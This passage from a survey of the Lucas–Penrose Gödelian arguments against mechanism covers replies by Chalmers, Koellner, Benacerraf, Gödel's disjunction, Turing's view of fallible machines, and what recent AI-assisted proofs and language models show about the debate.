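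Putnam suggested to Lucas in conversation that people might be inconsistent machines. Lucas answers that an inconsistent system proves every statement, while people reject many statements. He compares our contradictions to a machine's occasional malfunctions and says we withdraw contradictions when we notice them. He adds that Gödel's second theorem rules out only a proof of consistency inside the system, so a mind may still give informal reasons for its own consistency. He also holds that a mind has to assume its own consistency to think at all.

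These replies make it reasonable to hope that mathematics is consistent, but they don't show that mathematicians know it in a way no machine could. People can hold contradictory beliefs without accepting every statement, because they don't draw every conclusion that follows. Mathematicians once relied on an intuitive theory of sets that turned out to be contradictory, as Lucas himself mentions.

A machine can also withdraw its mistakes. Lucas says that Gödel's theorem would still apply to such a machine, but this depends on which of its statements we count, because the theorem requires a single set of statements that is consistent and that a program can list. A program can list everything the machine ever asserts, but that list may contain contradictions. The statements the machine never withdraws may be consistent, but if the machine works by trial and error, there may be no program that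 can list them.

### Being a machine without knowing which

In 1967 Paul Benacerraf raised the possibility that a mathematician could be a machine without knowing which one. Given a description of that machine, the mathematician might not recognise it or be able to tell whether it was consistent. Step 4 would then fail for that machine.

Lucas (2003) grants in *Satan stultified*, a reply to Benacerraf, that the argument needs philosophical premises as well as mathematical ones. One is his rule that the mechanist must name a machine. But mechanism is only the claim that some machine matches the mind, which could be true even if nobody could ever identify that machine.

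Koellner separates three claims about an idealised human mind, one with unlimited time that never makes a mistake:

- Some machine produces exactly the mathematical statements that the mind can prove.
- The mind knows that some machine does this.
- There is a particular machine of which the mind knows this.

The axioms of a formal system called EAT describe what an ideal mathematician could prove. This mathematician knows every logical truth and everything that follows from what it knows, knows only truths, and, whenever it knows something, knows that it knows it. William Reinhardt showed that these axioms are consistent with the mathematician being a machine, but not with its knowing which machine it is. Timothy Carlson showed in 2000 that they are also consistent with its knowing that it is a machine, without knowing which one.

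In *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), Penrose argued that we would recognise the system behind our own reasoning if we saw it. We would find its axioms obviously true and its rules valid, because we would not rely on rules that seem dubious to us. The philosopher David Chalmers disagreed in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics* (1995). He argued that the machine behind our reasoning might be a simulation of a whole brain that works on a statement for a while and then outputs "yes" or "no". Craig's method would turn it into a system of axioms and rules, but these could be as complicated as the brain. Language models pose the same difficulty, since nobody can tell from a model's billions of parameters whether every statement it would certify is true.

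In a reply to his critics, Penrose (1996) accepts that an algorithm we cannot know to be sound is logically possible, but he finds it implausible. People can see the truth of statements that the set theory ZF cannot prove, such as its Gödel sentence, and our remote ancestors had no use for an algorithm that could do this. Penrose thinks natural selection instead favoured a general capacity for understanding, which mathematicians later applied to new subjects. That may be right, but it supports his conclusion only if no algorithm can have such a capacity, which is the point in dispute.

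### Penrose's second argument

*Shadows of the Mind* also contains an argument that does not require us to recognise our own system. Penrose complained that of the nine commentators he was answering, only Chalmers had addressed it. Feferman (1995), in *Penrose's Gödelian Argument*, for example, corrected Penrose's treatment of ω-consistency, a correction Penrose accepted, but did not discuss the new argument. It runs roughly like this:

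1. Suppose that I am F, meaning that the formal system F captures every method of proof available to human mathematicians.
2. These methods are sound, so F is sound. Let F′ be F with the added axiom "I am F". Since the axiom is true by supposition, F′ is sound too.
3. The Gödel sentence G(F′) is therefore true, and F′ cannot prove it.
4. I have just shown that if I am F, then G(F′) is true. F captures all my methods of proof, so F can show this as well.
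5. F′ has the axiom "I am F", so it can now prove G(F′). This contradicts step 3.
6. Therefore I am not F, and the same goes for every other formal system.

Chalmers thinks that this argument avoids the obvious flaws of the earlier ones, but that step 2 contains a deeper one. The step assumes that I know my own reasoning to be sound. Following a suggestion by Daryl McCullough, Chalmers shows that this assumption leads to a contradiction even if nobody supposes that I am a machine. The proof resembles that of Gödel's second theorem, with "I am certain of" in place of "F proves":

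1. Let S be a sentence that is true exactly if I am not certain of S. Gödel's coding makes it possible to write such a sentence.
2. If I were certain of S, I would also be certain that I was certain of it. But S implies that I am not certain of it, so I would be certain of a contradiction.
3. I can follow this reasoning. I therefore know that if I am consistent, I am not certain of S, which makes S true.
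4. If I am also certain that I am consistent, I become certain of S. By step 2, I am then inconsistent.

Penrose's contradiction doesn't show that I am not the formal system F, because the mistake may be my certainty that I am sound. Chalmers concludes that we may be sound but cannot know it beyond all doubt.

Penrose replies that the contradiction disappears if we consider only certainty about statements that a particular program never halts. He describes an imaginary system that asserts exactly the true statements of this kind. It can assume without contradiction that its assertions are true, because the sentence S about this system is not of this kind, so the system never has to assert or deny it.

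This example is consistent, but the imaginary system can tell which programs halt, so it is not a machine. The contradiction returns for a machine. If a program can list everything the machine is certain of, "the machine is not certain of S" means that a program searching this list for S never halts. The restricted argument therefore shows at most that a machine could not both know which machine it is and be certain that it is sound. A mechanist can accept this and deny that mathematicians have both kinds of knowledge.

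Penrose thinks it is dangerous to give up the soundness of mathematical reasoning, because nearly all of science depends on mathematics. But Chalmers does not say that our reasoning is unsound, and we can rely on a method without being able to prove that it will never fail.

Logicians have also tried to formalize Penrose's argument. Shapiro, in *Mechanism, truth, and Penrose's new argument*, finds that it seems to need notions of truth and knowability that apply to every sentence, including sentences about truth and knowability, and that such notions make its premises inconsistent. The usual restrictions on these notions either invalidate the reasoning or require further assumptions. Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II*, develops a consistent system that can express the argument and proves that the argument is invalid there. The system can neither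 prove nor refute the claim that the mind surpasses every machine.

*Penrose's New Argument and Paradox* agrees that no consistent theory allows a straightforward version of the argument. But it also constructs a theory of truth and provability in which Penrose's overall strategy succeeds, so a defender could still try to argue for that theory. Koellner gives reasons to think no plausible change to the theory of truth would help.

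### Gödel's disjunction

In a 1951 lecture, Gödel argued that his theorems imply at least one of two things. Either the human mind "infinitely surpasses the powers of any finite machine", or there are equations for which no proof a human could conceive would decide whether they have whole-number solutions.

Let K be the set of all arithmetical statements that people could prove if they had unlimited time and made no mistakes, and assume that every statement in K is true.

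1. If no machine can list exactly the statements in K, the mind surpasses every machine.
2. If some machine can list them, K is the set of theorems of a sound formal system. By Gödel's first theorem, some true statement A is not in K.
3. The negation of A is false, so it isn't in K either. People can therefore never settle A.

This conclusion is weaker than Lucas's because it doesn't say which alternative holds. It also assumes less. The argument requires only that K in fact contains no falsehoods, so nobody has to identify the machine, see that its Gödel sentence is true or be certain of their own consistency. Gödel called the result a "mathematically established fact", and Koellner recounts how Reinhardt derived it from the axioms of EAT.

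Gödel believed that the mind surpasses every machine and that people can in principle solve every mathematical problem, but he did not think he could prove either claim. He allowed that there might be a machine equivalent to the mind in mathematics. In that case, he said, we could never be certain that everything the machine produced was true, and we would mistake our failure to understand ourselves for a lack of limits.

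The disjunction implies little about actual people, because it depends on the idealisation. Most logical truths are too long for anyone to read, yet the mind in EAT knows them all. People will only ever write down finitely many proofs, so a program could print them all from a table. Koellner accepts the idealisation for the sake of argument, but says he is ultimately sceptical of the terms of the whole debate.

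### Turing on machines that make mistakes

Turing discussed the same issue before Lucas did, in a lecture of February 1947. Jack Copeland's introduction to *The Essential Turing* (2004) describes it as the earliest known public lecture to mention computer intelligence. Turing noted that no machine can tell provable formulas from unprovable ones in every case. He said that a mathematician faced with such a problem would "search around and find new methods of proof" (quoted in Copeland, *The Mathematical Objection*, 2008).

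Turing pointed out that the theorems concern machines that never give a wrong answer, and he did not conclude from them that machines cannot be intelligent. He said, as quoted in Today in Science History's *Alan M. Turing Quotes*, that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent". Mathematicians make mistakes when they try new methods, so a fair comparison has to let the machine make mistakes too.

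We can write a program that takes any formal system with enough arithmetic and labels its Gödel sentence true. The label is correct exactly when the system is consistent. A mathematician who declares the sentence true without being able to tell whether the system is consistent does no better. If the mathematician declines to answer in such cases, they miss some Gödel sentences too.

In 1950 Turing called the argument from Gödel's theorem the "mathematical objection" to thinking machines. His short answer was that people had only asserted, "without any sort of proof", that the human intellect has no such limits. The philosopher C. H. Whiteley later illustrated one possible limit with the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". Anyone else can assert it without contradiction, but that doesn't make everyone else's mind superior to Lucas's.

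Scholars disagree about what Turing believed. Maguire, Moser and Maguire, in *A clarification on Turing's test and its implications for machine intelligence*, think that he sympathised with the mathematical objection. They cite his 1938 doctoral thesis, which gave intuition a role in mathematics that no formal logic could replace, and a 1948 report in which he wrote that human intelligence *seems* to find methods of ever-increasing power. Copeland's introduction, by contrast, calls Turing a leading early exponent of the theory that the brain is in effect a digital computer. Turing also wrote in the 1948 report that freedom from mistakes "is not a requirement for intelligence". The search for new methods could therefore be the work of a fallible machine.

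### What successful provers can show

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge found with Claude does not refute Lucas. In 1961 Lucas accepted that machines might do better than people in nearly every respect, and claimed only that each machine would be unable to prove its own Gödel sentence. The proof also doesn't show that AI can go beyond a fixed set of axioms, since Lean's kernel accepted it as following from such a set.

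Asking a language model about the Gödel sentence of Lean's axioms would not settle the question either. The model might generate the same argument a mathematician would give, that the sentence is true because the axioms are very probably consistent. But Lucas could reply that the model is a different machine from Lean and has a Gödel sentence of its own.

But step 4 of his argument fails for language models that make mistakes. Suppose that a program N, like D in the proof of the halting theorem, halts if and only if a particular model answers that N never halts. If we knew that the model was never wrong, we could conclude that N runs forever. But a real model might mistakenly answer that N never halts, and N would then halt. If the model always picks the most probable token and always stops, we can find out whether N halts by asking the model, but another program could do the same.

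Lucas also allowed that people might one day build something complex enough to answer every such question correctly. He said that it would no longer count as a machine, because nobody could understand its operation as the sum of the operations of its parts. Language models count as machines by this definition, however surprising their output, because they only calculate and choose at random among tokens.

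No list of solved problems could settle whether people surpass all machines. Maguire and colleagues prove that we can't determine which function a system computes from its answers alone, however many questions we ask, because some program gives the same answers to those questions and a different answer to another. This also applies to people, so the finite record of human mathematics is compatible with both of Gödel's alternatives.

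Evidence of a non-computable process in the brain would be more relevant. Penrose has proposed such a process, involving quantum gravity in microtubules, which are tiny tubes inside cells. Chalmers comments that a reader who rejects the Gödelian arguments has little reason to accept this proposal.

The recent results bear on Penrose's argument from plausibility. In 1996 he found it extremely hard to see how natural selection or deliberate AI construction could produce an algorithm with all of human mathematical ability. AI systems have since helped to prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations, which makes it harder to argue that such work needs a non-computable faculty. However, people chose the axioms those systems used. Lean's axioms imply that ZF is consistent, so a prover that uses them goes beyond ZF. But we cannot infer from its success how people came to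 trust those axioms or whether a machine could also have chosen them.
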